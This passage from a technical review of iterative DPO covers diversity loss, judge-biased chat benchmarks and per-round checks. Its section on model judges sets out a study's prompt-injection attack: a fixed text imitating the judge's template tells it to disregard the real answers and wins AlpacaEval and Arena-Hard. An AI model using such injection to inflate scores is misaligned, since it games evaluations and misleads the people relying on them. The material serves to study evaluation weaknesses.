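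Wolf and colleagues warn of the same problem in reinforcement learning, where continuing to train from the latest policy may leave too little variety for later rounds to improve anything. In DPO, the squeezing effect can reduce variety further.

Direct evidence that iterative DPO reduces the diversity of a model's answers is limited. In the temporal self-rewarding experiments, the representations of the chosen and rejected answers in each pair converged. This is consistent with a loss of diversity, but it doesn't show how many different answers a model can still give. Shen and colleagues measured high similarity among answers from a single model, which doesn't show a change between rounds.

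Mixing in older or external data, as DICE does, may slow the loss of diversity. The best share of original preference pairs was 50% for Zephyr but 10% for Llama-3, whose own answers were better. Higher sampling temperatures and new prompts are other obvious remedies, but there is little evidence for either.

### When model judges score the benchmark

A policy can learn a judge's preferences without becoming more useful to users, and the usual chat benchmarks may not reveal this. GPT-4's preferences often shape both the training pairs and the test results, as they did with Zephyr. Fu and Xue used UltraRM-13B both to rank the training pairs and to report a "gold" reward, although they measured win rates with a different model.

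*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an LLM judge can strongly favor answers of no quality. It tested "null models", which ignored the prompt and always returned the same text. Texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt template. It told the judge to disregard the answers above, then supplied a fake instruction to output nothing, along with two empty answers. The judge compared these instead of the real answers, rated them equal and defaulted to the one in first position. The text arranged the labels so that this choice counted as a win for the null model, whichever order the real answers appeared in.

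| Benchmark | Null model, handwritten text | Null model, after automatic search | Best verified real model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 67.2 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The automatic search used GPT-4's verdicts on UltraFeedback prompts to find a better opening for the text, so Zheng and colleagues didn't need the benchmarks' questions. The length correction raised the null models' scores further because their answers were short. An ordinary training loop is very unlikely to find such a text, because it learns only from answers the policy already writes. The attack therefore doesn't explain the gains reported for iterative DPO, but it shows that a high score alone can't establish that a model is useful.

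Less deliberate choices also inflate scores. Dong and colleagues' model scored 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with one configuration of the GPT-4 judge and 37.2% with another. Shen and colleagues reported whichever round scored highest on Arena-Hard, which hides any later decline. Chen and colleagues tuned DICE on AlpacaEval 2 itself, although they did check one setting, the share of old data, on Arena-Hard. The share that scored best on AlpacaEval was also best or tied for best there for both models.

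The 2025 and 2026 evaluations that are hardest to exploit use a program to check results. The mathematics tests described earlier compare the final answer with a known one. tau2-bench tests agents on customer-service tasks in areas such as airlines, retail and banking, and checks their actions and the resulting state of a database. An agent that gives the same answer every time fails every task that requires a change to the database.

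Such tests can still leak into training. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports that DPO raised the share of retail tasks with a correct database from 46% to 49%. But the preference pairs used for training were filtered with the benchmark's notes on which actions were correct, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. Open-ended conversation has no program to check it, and Chatbot Arena needs weeks or months to collect enough human votes on a new model.

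### How much of the chat gain survives

Dong and colleagues evaluated the same SFT, offline DPO and iterative DPO models on six academic tests and on the chat benchmarks, so the two sets of results can be compared directly.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | Average of six academic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2% | 5.6 | 74.2 | 63.5 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4 | 79.8 | 65.8 |
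| Iterative DPO | 31.3% | 29.1 | 80.7 | 66.0–66.3 |

Iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval but by at most half a point on the academic tests. Offline DPO achieved 58% of iterative DPO's improvement on AlpacaEval and between 83% and 93% of its improvement on the academic average. That range arises because the paper reports two different TruthfulQA scores for the iterative model. The extra rounds therefore changed how the model wrote far more than what it could do. The chat gain may still be real, since better conversation needn't improve answers to science questions, but the evidence for it depends on the AlpacaEval judge.

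Further training to raise chat scores can lower performance on other tasks. Dong and colleagues did not adopt a version that scored 44.8% on AlpacaEval and 35.7 on Arena-Hard because its academic scores dropped significantly. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat-only run lost 12 points on Math500.

Human evidence is strongest for training without repeated rounds. Voters on Chatbot Arena moved Gemma-2-9B-it up 11 places after one round of SimPO on its own answers, and raters clearly preferred online to offline DPO in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The evidence for classic loops of several rounds is much weaker. Yuan and colleagues compared answers to only 50 prompts, and Dong and colleagues read answers to some randomly chosen prompts but reported no scores. People will probably notice some improvement from a loop, but not one as large as the rise in win rate. Gains from checkable rewards can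 be discounted less, because the same kind of program can verify them on new problems.

### Checks for each round

A small group can catch most of these failures with about 500 prompts that it never trains on. At the rate estimated earlier for A100s, writing one answer to each takes about seven minutes on a single GPU. After every round, the group should check the following:

1. **Length.** Compare the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers before training, and adjust the penalty if they differ much. Then measure the new policy's answers on the held-out prompts.
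2. **A second judge.** Score the held-out answers with a judge from a different family that played no part in the ranking. If the training judge's score rises and the second judge's falls, stop. With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so a fall as large as DICE's in its third round would be visible.
3. **The chosen answers' implicit reward.** In the tool-use experiments, which covered 16 DPO settings, one run's score on banking tasks collapsed to 0.01, and another run forgot much of what it knew about airline and retail tasks. Whether the implicit reward of the chosen answers stayed positive was a better guide to good checkpoints than the margin or the accuracy on pairs. A negative value isn't always a failure, since probability can move to better answers, but it is a reason to look at samples.
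4. **Variety.** Record how many prompts the loop skips because all the answers tie. On mathematics problems, also compare the share solved in one attempt with the share solved in eight. If the first rises while the second falls, the model is becoming more consistent but losing solutions it used to find.
5. **Checkable skills.** Run short tests of mathematics, code and instruction-following, even if the training concerns only chat.
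6. **Human reading.** Compare 50 answers with the previous round's without knowing which is which. The standard error is about 7 points, so this finds only obvious faults, such as padding or invented facts.

The group should also keep the policy from every round, because the last one is often not the best. It can use one benchmark to choose among them, but should report the result on a held-out benchmark.
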